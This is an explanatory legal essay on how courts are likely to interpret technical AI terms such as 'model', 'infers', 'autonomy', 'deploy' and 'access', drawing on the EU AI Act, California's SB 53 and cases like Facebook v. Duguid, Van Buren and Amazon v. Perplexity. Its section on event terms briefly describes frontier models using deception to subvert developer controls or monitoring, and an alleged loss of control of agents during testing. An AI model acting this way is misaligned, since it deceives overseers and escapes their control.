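# How courts are likely to interpret technical AI concepts in litigation

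## Which technical AI terms will courts have to interpret, and why does it matter?

Statutes, contracts and lawsuits about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on words that engineers coined or gave new meanings to, such as "model", "infers", "autonomy" and "loss of control". When the parties disagree about what such a word means, a judge decides. The judge may start from the word's ordinary meaning, which is how a competent general reader would understand it, or treat it as a term of art and give it the meaning it has in a particular trade or science. That choice can determine whether a company owes a safety duty.

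The two most important laws here are the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which governs AI systems and general-purpose AI models in the European Union, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. SB 53 requires developers of the most computation-heavy models to publish information about those models and report dangerous incidents. The largest of these developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

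Regulators can publish their own interpretation of a term, but it is not final. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the United States, *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) cites *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that stopped courts from deferring to a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute, and concludes that legislators now have to get definitions right in the statute. *Loper Bright* does not govern California's SB 53, which is state law, but SB 53 also gives no agency the power to rewrite its definitions. California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes, once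 a year, to "frontier model" and two related terms.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called model weights. The weights start out more or less random. To train a language model, engineers run software that gives the model a stretch of text and has it compute a probability for every possible next word. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers don't write the resulting weights by hand, and they can't simply read off what a given weight is for. SB 53 defines "model weight" similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

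A second phase turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning), then reward it for outputs that people or automated tests score highly (reinforcement learning). The arithmetic required for all this training is called training compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Engineers use the term "inference" for running the finished model on new input, normally with its weights fixed. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definition of AI most legislators have borrowed, gives the example of a program that recognises objects in pictures. The network takes in the pixels, performs additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations, and outputs a label. A language model does much the same to produce one word (strictly, a fragment of text), then adds that word to its input and runs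 again.

An AI model does nothing until someone builds software around it, and the model and that software together form the AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A chatbot is a simple system that passes the user's message to the model, shows the reply and waits. In an agent, the software also gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The software carries out the commands that the model writes, feeds back the results and runs the model again, sometimes for hundreds of steps with nobody approving each one. California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI described agents as software that uses models and tools to perform tasks "with limited human direction",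 as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The distinction between model and system can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components added at the system level had elicited the behaviour.

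### One definition in two laws

Article 3(1) of the AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) defines "AI system", and section 22757.11(b) of SB 53 defines "artificial intelligence model". The two definitions share most of their wording, and both derive from a recommendation the OECD adopted in May 2019 and revised in November 2023.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | SB 53, section 22757.11(b) |
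|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | AI system | AI system | AI system | Artificial intelligence model |
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| **Autonomy** | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "varies in its level of autonomy" |
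| **Objectives** | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| **Infer** | absent: systems "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers", from input, "how to generate outputs" | "infers", from input, "how to generate outputs" | can "infer", from input, "how to generate outputs" |
| Adaptiveness | absent | varies "after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | absent |

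The OECD and EU texts influenced each other. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act, preserved by Digital Policy Alert, already contained "explicit or implicit objectives" but not "infers". Five months later the OECD approved its revision with both expressions, and the final Act has both. Sun and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the OECD revised its text with the European negotiations in mind, and the negotiators then moved towards the OECD's text. California's version in SB 53 came from SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Adams and colleagues also trace that bill's version back to the OECD's.

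The OECD said it dropped "human-defined" because a developer may program a system's objectives directly, but objectives may also be implicit in rules that a person specified, or arise when the system learns new ones. In the part of the Aspen Digital handbook by Custis, Walker and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell objects that the revision removes the human developers from view, and asks what an implicit objective is. Mitchell guesses that one example might be a system that is told to make a sandwich and sets itself the goal of fetching the bread, but admits that the phrase may refer to something else. A company's lawyers can easily argue that a phrase is unclear if a leading researcher cannot tell what it covers.

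The row on autonomy contains an accidental ambiguity. The OECD dropped "operate with varying levels" because a reader might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time, which the OECD did not mean. The European legislators kept the older phrase. The Californian wording is even more open to this reading, since a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" is, grammatically, one system that varies. A developer could argue that SB 53 does not cover a model with a fixed degree of autonomy. A court would probably reject the argument, because it would leave the statute with little effect and because section 5(b) directs judges to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. Evidence that the drafters did mean autonomy that changes would alter this prediction, but the legislature's findings at the start of the act contain none.

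California took a definition written for AI systems and applied it to models. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" on its own. Neither text would therefore give a court much help in deciding whether a safety filter or a set of tools is part of the regulated "model".

It is uncertain how much weight courts will give to the definitions' common origin. In the EU, *Recital 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for the definition to be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. A recital guides the reading of an EU law without creating duties, but this one gives lawyers a reason to cite the OECD's explanations. SB 53 has no similar statement about its definition of a model. The OECD also says that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", in a statement quoted by Sun and colleagues.

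### Scope terms and event terms

Scope terms are technical terms that determine whom a law covers, such as "frontier model" in SB 53. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A company that has never trained or started training such a model has no duties under the act. Lawyers can argue about a scope term before any harm has occurred, and most of the evidence is in the developer's training records.

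Other words decide which events trigger a duty. The main event term in SB 53 is "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, alteration of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
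- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer that discovers such an incident has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The parties will argue about whether an event met the definition after it has happened, using logs and hindsight. A narrow reading of an event term excuses one unfiled report, while a narrow reading of a scope term exempts a developer from the whole statute.

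A legal term for an event can be much narrower than the same words in conversation. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under the third heading of SB 53, however, a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury.

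In SB 53, the meaning of "critical safety incident" also determines which employees have whistleblower protection. The act protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The definition of an incident is slightly wider in the whistleblower provisions than elsewhere in the act, since a theft of model weights qualifies even if it leads only to property damage.

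### Four routes to a judge

The most direct route is enforcement by a public authority. Only the Attorney General may sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. No judge will rule on that accusation in a penalty action unless the Attorney General brings a case. The state brought its November 2026 suit under older law, California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Neither defines "autonomous" or "loss of control", so a judge who needs those words will have to interpret them without a statutory definition.

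Enforcement of the AI Act is split between the Commission and national authorities. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amending regulation of July 2026 also gave the office exclusive supervision of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines (Orrick, 2026, *EU AI Act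 Update*), though the European Parliament notes that there are exceptions. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems, but they have been slow to form. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact (高, 2026).

Private parties bring technical terms to court when they sue for damages. Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions one such case, a suit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. These plaintiffs rely on general liability law, and the technical dispute is about what the software is and what its maker could have foreseen. SB 53 creates no damages claim for injured members of the public, but it lets a covered employee sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees if successful. Such a case could require a judge to interpret "catastrophic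 risk" long before the Attorney General files anything.

A company can also challenge a law before anyone enforces it. In December 2025, days before a California statute on the disclosure of training data took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block its enforcement, alleging that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In such a challenge, the judge has to interpret the statute without the facts of an actual violation, so hypothetical cases at the edge of a definition matter more than they would in an ordinary trial.

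The remaining route exists only in the EU. Suppose a national authority orders a lender to make its credit-scoring software comply with the AI Act, and the lender replies that the software is not an "AI system" because it does not infer anything. The national court can pause the case and ask the CJEU what Article 3(1) means. A court whose decision the parties cannot appeal must normally do so. The CJEU interprets the provision, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the software. If the Commission itself fines a model provider, the provider can challenge the fine directly before the EU courts.

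### "Deploy"

Engineers say they deploy a model when they put it into working use, whether the users are customers or colleagues. In SB 53, "deploy" means making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A laboratory could therefore have thousands of its own researchers use its most capable model daily for a year without deploying it under SB 53. The transparency report that SB 53 requires at or before deployment would not yet be due, though a large developer would still have to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, so a company that runs a system only for its own staff can be a deployer without having deployed anything under SB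 53.

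## How do courts decide what a technical word in a law about software means?

A judge would readily apply SB 53's definition of "deploy," even though engineers use the word differently, because a legislature's own definition of a word takes priority over its other meanings. Interpretation is harder when the statute doesn't define the word, or when the definition contains another word that the parties dispute.

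American judges typically work through five questions, in roughly this order:

1. Does the statute define the word?
2. If not, does the word have its ordinary meaning, or is it a term of art?
3. What do the grammar of the sentence and the rest of the statute suggest?
4. What was the legislature trying to achieve?
5. Would a proposed reading have consequences that the legislature can hardly have wanted?

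In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court restated the rule that judges must follow an explicit definition "even if it varies from a term's ordinary meaning" (Barrett, 2021). A definition introduced by "means", as in SB 53, is normally complete, while one introduced by "includes" can cover things it doesn't list. The US defence authorisation act of 2018, which Adams and colleagues reproduce, provides that artificial intelligence "includes" five kinds of system or technique, so a lawyer could argue that a sixth kind also qualifies.

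When a law doesn't define a word, judges look mainly at dictionaries, preferably ones from around the time the law was enacted. Whether they choose the word's ordinary or technical meaning depends on whom the legislature was addressing and on what subject. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit, because the law used the words as people do in commerce and at meals. Judges have more reason to adopt the technical meaning when a statute is about computers.

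The fifth question matters more for criminal statutes. If the wording is still ambiguous after the judge has tried every other method of interpretation, the rule of lenity requires the judge to choose the reading that favours the defendant.

### Grammar: *Facebook v. Duguid*

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The act defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called" and can dial them. After "called", the definition adds a comma and the words "using a random or sequential number generator".

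Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but in 2014 he began receiving texts warning that someone had tried to log in to one. A previous owner of his phone number may have signed up for the warnings. He couldn't make them stop, so he sued Facebook. Facebook's equipment stored numbers and texted them automatically, but it did not generate numbers at random or in sequence. The case therefore depended on whether the law's phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to "produce" or also to "store". Six federal appeals courts had split three to three on this question.

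In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), all nine Supreme Court justices decided for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied first on the series-qualifier canon, a presumption that a modifier after a list of parallel verbs applies to every verb in the list. She gave the example of a teacher who forbids students to complete or check homework using homework-help websites, which nobody would read as a ban on completing homework. The two verbs in the statute also share one object ("telephone numbers to be called"), so it would be odd to apply the modifier to only one of them, and the comma before the modifier suggests that it applies to the whole phrase. Duguid argued for a competing presumption, that a modifier applies to the last thing before it. Sotomayor answered that the last thing before it was "telephone numbers to be called", not one of the verbs, so this presumption didn't support his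 reading.

The two readings sorted equipment very differently:

| Equipment | Qualification applies to both verbs (Facebook) | Qualification applies to "produce" only (Duguid) |
|---|---|---|
| Generates phone numbers at random or in sequence and dials them | Autodialer | Autodialer |
| Uses a number generator to choose the order in which to call an existing list | Autodialer, according to a footnote in the opinion | Autodialer |
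| Texts stored numbers when a login looks suspicious | Not an autodialer | Autodialer |
| Ordinary smartphone | Not an autodialer | Autodialer, according to the Court; Duguid denied it |

The reading in the second row did not last long in the western states. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the generator must generate telephone numbers, and that shuffling an existing list is not enough. Most modern marketing equipment dials from lists, so the definition now covers little of it.

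The rest of the statute supported the same reading as the grammar. Congress had prohibited autodialer calls to emergency lines and calls that tie up several lines of one business at once, which are the particular dangers of dialling at random or in sequence. Duguid replied that Congress wanted to protect privacy generally, but the Supreme Court held that a broad purpose does not prove a broad definition. It also gave weight to the consequence in the last row of the table, that if smartphones were autodialers, their owners could owe $500 for each automatic reply they sent.

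Duguid answered the smartphone problem by arguing that a phone needs a human to operate it. Sotomayor rejected this in a footnote that lawyers will probably quote in AI cases. She wrote that all devices need some human intervention, and the Court declined to adopt a reading that would require judges to decide "how much automation is too much". The Court could decline because the statute didn't refer to degrees of automation. The AI Act and SB 53 refer to "levels" or a "level" of autonomy, so a judge applying them may not be able to avoid that question.

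Duguid's last argument was that number generators were becoming obsolete and that his reading would keep the law useful. The justices replied that his quarrel was with Congress. The decision's clearest lesson for AI legislation is that if a legislature defines its target by a particular technique and the industry then abandons that technique, an American court is unlikely to extend the definition to the replacement.

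Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but objected to the emphasis on the series-qualifier canon. He pointed out that readers would understand a law against hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet" to protect every rhino, because they know what rhinos look like. His point is a good one, and it matters more for technical statutes than he noted. A judge without comparable knowledge of how software works is less able to correct for misleading grammar, and may rely on the grammar more.

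### A term of art: *Van Buren v. United States*

Two months later the Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access, and it lets victims sue. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. His department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and he received 18 months in prison.

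In everyday English, Van Buren had plainly exceeded his authorized access. But the CFAA defines the phrase as using permitted access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain", and the case depended on the meaning of "so". The government argued that it referred to all the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. Barrett, with five other justices, held that "so" refers only to a way of obtaining information that the definition has already mentioned, which is using a computer one may access. An employee therefore commits a crime under this clause by getting into a folder that is closed to him, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason.

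Finally, the government argued that any ordinary speaker would say Van Buren had exceeded his access. Barrett replied that the statutory definition displaces ordinary usage. She added that "access" has a "well established" technical meaning in computing, which is to enter a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Under that meaning, people exceed their access when they enter a part of the system they have no right to enter.

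The structure of the provision supported this. Barrett read both of its branches as a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't enter the system, or the relevant part of it. The government's reading would have made purpose irrelevant to the first branch and decisive for the second, and the government couldn't explain the difference. The definitions of "damage" and "loss" also concerned technological harm, such as corrupted files, which misusing a database does not cause if the database stays intact. Barrett's last point was that the government's reading would have made it a crime for an employee to send a personal email from a work computer against company policy.

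A gate is a metaphor, though, and the Court left open whether it must be technological, like a password, or could be a written rule. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that Barrett cited the computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr five times without deciding this question, on which Kerr had urged a test based on code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found the omission odd because most of the reasoning points towards technological barriers. It relayed Kerr's suggestion that leaving the question open may have been necessary to secure a six-justice majority.

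### AI agents and "authorization"

If a customer lets an AI agent use their online account but the website forbids it, is the agent's access authorized? Before 2026, the nearest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that collected people's contacts from several social networks in one place. According to Mondaq's summary, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have voluntarily given that party their login details, and that continuing to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

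Amazon relied on that case when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Amazon had twice told Perplexity to keep its agent out. It complained that it couldn't block the agent because Comet's user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website, didn't identify the agent.

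In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's authorization. On this reading, access is unauthorized if the website refuses it, even when the user has agreed. The appeals court suspended the injunction within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). At the hearing in June, one of the appeal judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to the new tools (Law360, *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*).

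On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside without deciding what "authorization" means. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. He began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. He read "whoever" to mean a person, and found that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He then relied on *Van Buren*, which had established that access means entry. Because Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer and never directly with Amazon's, he concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

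Smith also relied on lenity, the rule that ambiguous criminal laws are read in the defendant's favor, and on the consequences of the opposite reading. If Perplexity were trespassing, its customers might be guilty of aiding a crime by shopping, and he thought it unlikely that Congress wanted that. He distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had assumed that access took place and had discussed only whether it was authorized.

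The conclusion that software is not a "whoever" is probably right, but Smith cited strange sources for it. He took his statutory definition from section 921 of the federal criminal code, in the chapter on firearms, and added the *Cambridge English Dictionary*. The CFAA has its own definition of "person" in section 1030(e)(12), which lists individuals, firms and various institutions and ends with "legal or other entity". That definition would very likely have led to the same conclusion.

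Smith's treatment of California's parallel statute is a bigger weakness. That law also covers anyone who *causes* a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for what to do on Amazon's pages, which looks much like causing input. Smith conceded that the state definition might be broader but disposed of the claim in a paragraph, on the ground that the focus was "still on the person accessing or causing the access". That reasoning doesn't explain why only the user counts as causing the access. A California state court could reasonably disagree, and federal courts would have to follow the state's Supreme Court on a question of California law.

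Reactions mostly favoured the result. The commentator Kieran McCarthy had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort", and in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) he wrote that the appeal judges seemed to agree. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, praised a "commonsense technical interpretation".

The decision is narrow by its own terms. It concerns the likelihood of success on an early record, and Smith left open both liability in tort and whether a company might control an agent closely enough to count as entering a website itself. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, infers that agents with more autonomy, or in more direct contact with a website's servers,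 could still create liability. An agent that opens websites from the developer's own data centre would be the obvious test, because the developer could not argue that the user's computer entered the site.

Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit for a rehearing on 18 August, FindLaw reported. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block the agent and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had since filed an amended complaint in the district court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the appeal judges. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the August opinion assumed, the question of access reopens, and a court may finally have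 to decide whose authorization an agent needs. The older precedent, *Power Ventures*, is still binding in the Ninth Circuit and favours the website on that question, since the defendant there lost despite having a user's consent.

### How the Court of Justice reads

The CJEU's standard formula for interpreting a provision is to consider its wording, its context and the aims of the rules to which it belongs. American courts ask similar questions, but the CJEU reads the wording in light of those aims from the start, not only when the text leaves the meaning unsettled.

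EU legislation exists in 24 official languages and every version is equally authentic, so the EU's Court of Justice can't rely much on the exact wording of any one version. Where the English text of the AI Act has "infers", the French has "déduit", which is closer to "deduces". When the versions diverge, the Court looks to the general scheme and purpose of the law. It also gives most terms an autonomous EU meaning, which doesn't depend on how any one country's law uses the word. If a term has no definition, the Court begins with its usual meaning in everyday language, as it did for "parody" in *Deckmyn* (2014).

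In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the Court applied this method to software. Under an EU directive, a software company that has sold a copy of a program in the EU can no longer control the resale of that copy. Oracle let customers download its programs under permanent licences, and argued that it had licensed the programs, not sold them. The Court defined a sale as the transfer of ownership in tangible or intangible property for payment, and held that a download with a permanent licence qualified. It reasoned that suppliers could otherwise escape the rule just by calling their contracts licences.

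In *Duguid*, the US Supreme Court also faced a law that technology had partly overtaken, but it told the plaintiff to take his complaint to Congress. The European court chose the reading that kept the rule effective. A developer that argues the AI Act has a gap should therefore expect the EU Court of Justice to be less receptive than the US Supreme Court would be to the same argument.

But reading a law for its purpose does not always widen it. In *Tom Kabinet* (2019), the CJEU refused to extend the *UsedSoft* result to e-books, which fall under a different directive, partly because the drafting documents showed that the legislature had wanted to treat physical and digital copies differently. Drafting history could matter for the AI Act too, since "infers" was missing from the European Parliament's June 2023 draft and a company could argue that legislators added it to exclude some systems.

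### How much weight an agency's reading carries

Under *Chevron* deference, engineers and other specialists at federal agencies could settle the meaning of many technical terms, as long as their reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright* abolished that rule, so judges must now find the best reading themselves.

Courts may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left standing, its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. An interpretation counts for more if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, so an agency's account of how developers measure training compute would probably carry more weight with a judge than its opinion on what "catastrophic" means. Congress can also expressly give an agency the power to define a term, in which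 case the judge checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

The autodialer law shows how this has worked for technical terms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had held since 2003 that equipment dialling from stored lists could be an autodialer. Although *Duguid* came three years before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court settled the definition there without discussing the FCC's view. *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) concerned whether a "telephone facsimile machine" includes an online fax service. The Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits are not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the autodialer law, though they should give it appropriate respect.

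California's own test for deferring to agencies, from *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), applies to SB 53. If the legislature has delegated rulemaking power to an agency, the agency's regulations bind the courts when they are within that power and reasonably necessary. When an agency only interprets the law, the weight courts give its view depends on the circumstances. They give it more weight if the text is technical and the agency has expertise that judges lack, and more still if senior officials considered the matter carefully and the agency has held the same view over time.

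If California's Office of Emergency Services published a web page on what counts as "loss of control" under SB 53, a court would probably give it modest weight. The office would have practical experience with incident reports, but it has no special expertise in machine learning, and an informal page is easy to change. A court would give more weight to a detailed document that the office wrote after public consultation and applied consistently for several years.

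Article 96 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply the definition of an AI system. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they do constrain the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the CJEU held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it cannot depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A provider that relied on the guidelines would therefore have a decent argument against a Commission fine, but a much weaker one against a rival or national authority that asked a court for a different reading.

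### How judges learn the technology

The meaning of a statute is a question of law, so an expert witness may not simply tell an American judge the answer. Experts may explain how a system works and how people in the field use a word. Before a jury hears them, the judge must decide whether their methods are reliable. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) suggested asking whether others can test the method, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it produces errors and how widely specialists accept it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny from scientists to engineers. California courts screen expert testimony in a similar way under *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012).

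In complicated cases, particularly patent cases, judges also hold tutorials, in which each side explains the technology before arguing about the law. A federal judge may appoint a neutral expert, though few do. On appeal, outsiders can submit friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs. Outsiders have less opportunity to contribute in the EU. When a national court refers a question to the CJEU, only the parties to the national case, the member states, the Commission and sometimes other EU institutions can submit observations. A group of engineers with a view on what "infers" means would have to join the national case or persuade a government to adopt its argument.

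Judges do not reliably adopt engineers' usage, even when they are better informed. In *Duguid*, the computer scientist Henning Schulzrinne, a former chief technology officer of the FCC, filed a brief supporting Duguid, who lost, and the Supreme Court did not discuss it. The Court did use a brief from a trade association for call-centre businesses to answer Duguid's objection that nobody "stores" numbers with a number generator. The association had found patents from as early as 1988 for devices that used such a generator to store numbers for later dialling, and the justices cited these to show that the statutory phrase was "less odd as a technical matter" than it sounded. They had already reached their reading by grammar and used the engineering evidence to defend it.

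*Van Buren* is the best example of a court adopting the specialists' sense of a word. Even there, Justice Barrett found the computing sense of "access" in a general dictionary, the *American Heritage*, and it agreed with the reading she had already reached from the statute's definition.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the technical explanation had more influence. For the clearest account of the system, Smith quoted the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI had joined. The account traces which computers exchange data with each other and ends by stating that Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers", using the word the judges had to interpret. An engineer working for Amazon could have accurately described the same system by saying that Perplexity's computer chooses each click. Smith's opinion shows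 a good understanding of the network connections, but they mattered only because he had made the legal choice to interpret "access" as entry.

Amazon also had an expert, but in its opinion the court mentions the expert only when discussing harm. The expert's declaration about security risks did little to help Amazon because, according to Perplexity, the expert had been unable to fully reproduce those risks.

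Courts are most likely to adopt engineers' usage when the statute leaves a word undefined, specialists agree on its meaning, and that meaning fits the surrounding text without making ordinary people liable. "Access" met the last two conditions well enough. "Autonomy" and "objective" fail the second because researchers disagree about what they mean, and a judge who hears two credible experts define a word differently will probably go back to the dictionary and the purpose of the act. A judge would be less likely to do so if a widely adopted technical standard defined the word, especially if the standard existed before the dispute began. Patent law is the main exception because judges interpreting patent claims must ask how a person skilled in the field would understand the words.

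## What have patent and copyright courts said a neural network is?

Judges in patent cases read technical words as a specialist would, and they have made some of the first rulings on what AI models are. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple calculating units ("neurons") and multiply them by weights. The UK Supreme Court has classed such a network as a computer program. In copyright law, a Munich court has held that a network can contain copies of song lyrics, while a London judge held that another network contained no copies of photographs. The judges were applying different statutes to different evidence, so these rulings conflict less than they seem to.

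### Claim construction in the United States

A patent ends with its claims, numbered sentences that define what nobody else may make, use or sell without the owner's permission. In claim construction, a court decides what the words of those claims mean. The Supreme Court held in *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996) that this decision belongs to the judge, not the jury. Herbert Markman had patented a system for tracking clothes through a dry-cleaning shop, and his claims required it to keep track of "inventory". Westview's product recorded invoices but not individual garments. A jury found infringement, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because he read "inventory" to include the clothes. The Supreme Court upheld his power to do so, reasoning that judges have more practice at interpreting documents and that a patent should mean the same thing in every courtroom.

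*Phillips v. AWH* (2005) set out how courts interpret patent claims. The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, held that a claim term has the meaning it would have had to a person of ordinary skill in the field who read the whole patent at the time of the invention. Judges therefore look first at the claims, the specification (the patent's technical description) and the record of the applicant's dealings with the patent office, and give less weight to dictionaries and expert witnesses. The disputed word in *Phillips* was "baffles", meaning steel plates inside the walls of buildings such as prisons. The court refused to limit it to slanted plates merely because the specification showed slanted ones.

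In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), the Supreme Court made it harder to overturn a trial judge's findings about what a patent's technical terms mean to experts. Teva's claim to a multiple sclerosis drug specified a "molecular weight", and chemists have at least three ways of calculating a mixture's average molecular weight. The trial judge accepted the evidence of Teva's expert about which one a chemist would understand the term to mean. The Supreme Court held that an appeal court may reject such a finding only for clear error, although it decides the final meaning of the claim afresh. Teva still lost, because the Federal Circuit reconsidered the case and again found the claim too unclear to be valid.

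One vague noun can also make a patent claim invalid. US law lets inventors describe part of an invention by its function, as a "means for" doing something, but the claim then covers only the structure the patent describes for performing that function, and its equivalents. Lawyers used to avoid this limit by writing "module" or "unit" instead of "means". In *Williamson v. Citrix* (2015), the Federal Circuit considered a patent on online classrooms that claimed a "distributed learning control module" ("learning" here referred to human students). The court held that "module" was only a placeholder for any software or hardware that performs the function, so the limit applied and the patent had to disclose a method for performing it. The patent disclosed none, so the claims that used the phrase were invalid. A claim to a "machine learning module for detecting fraud" runs the same risk unless the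 patent explains how the module works.

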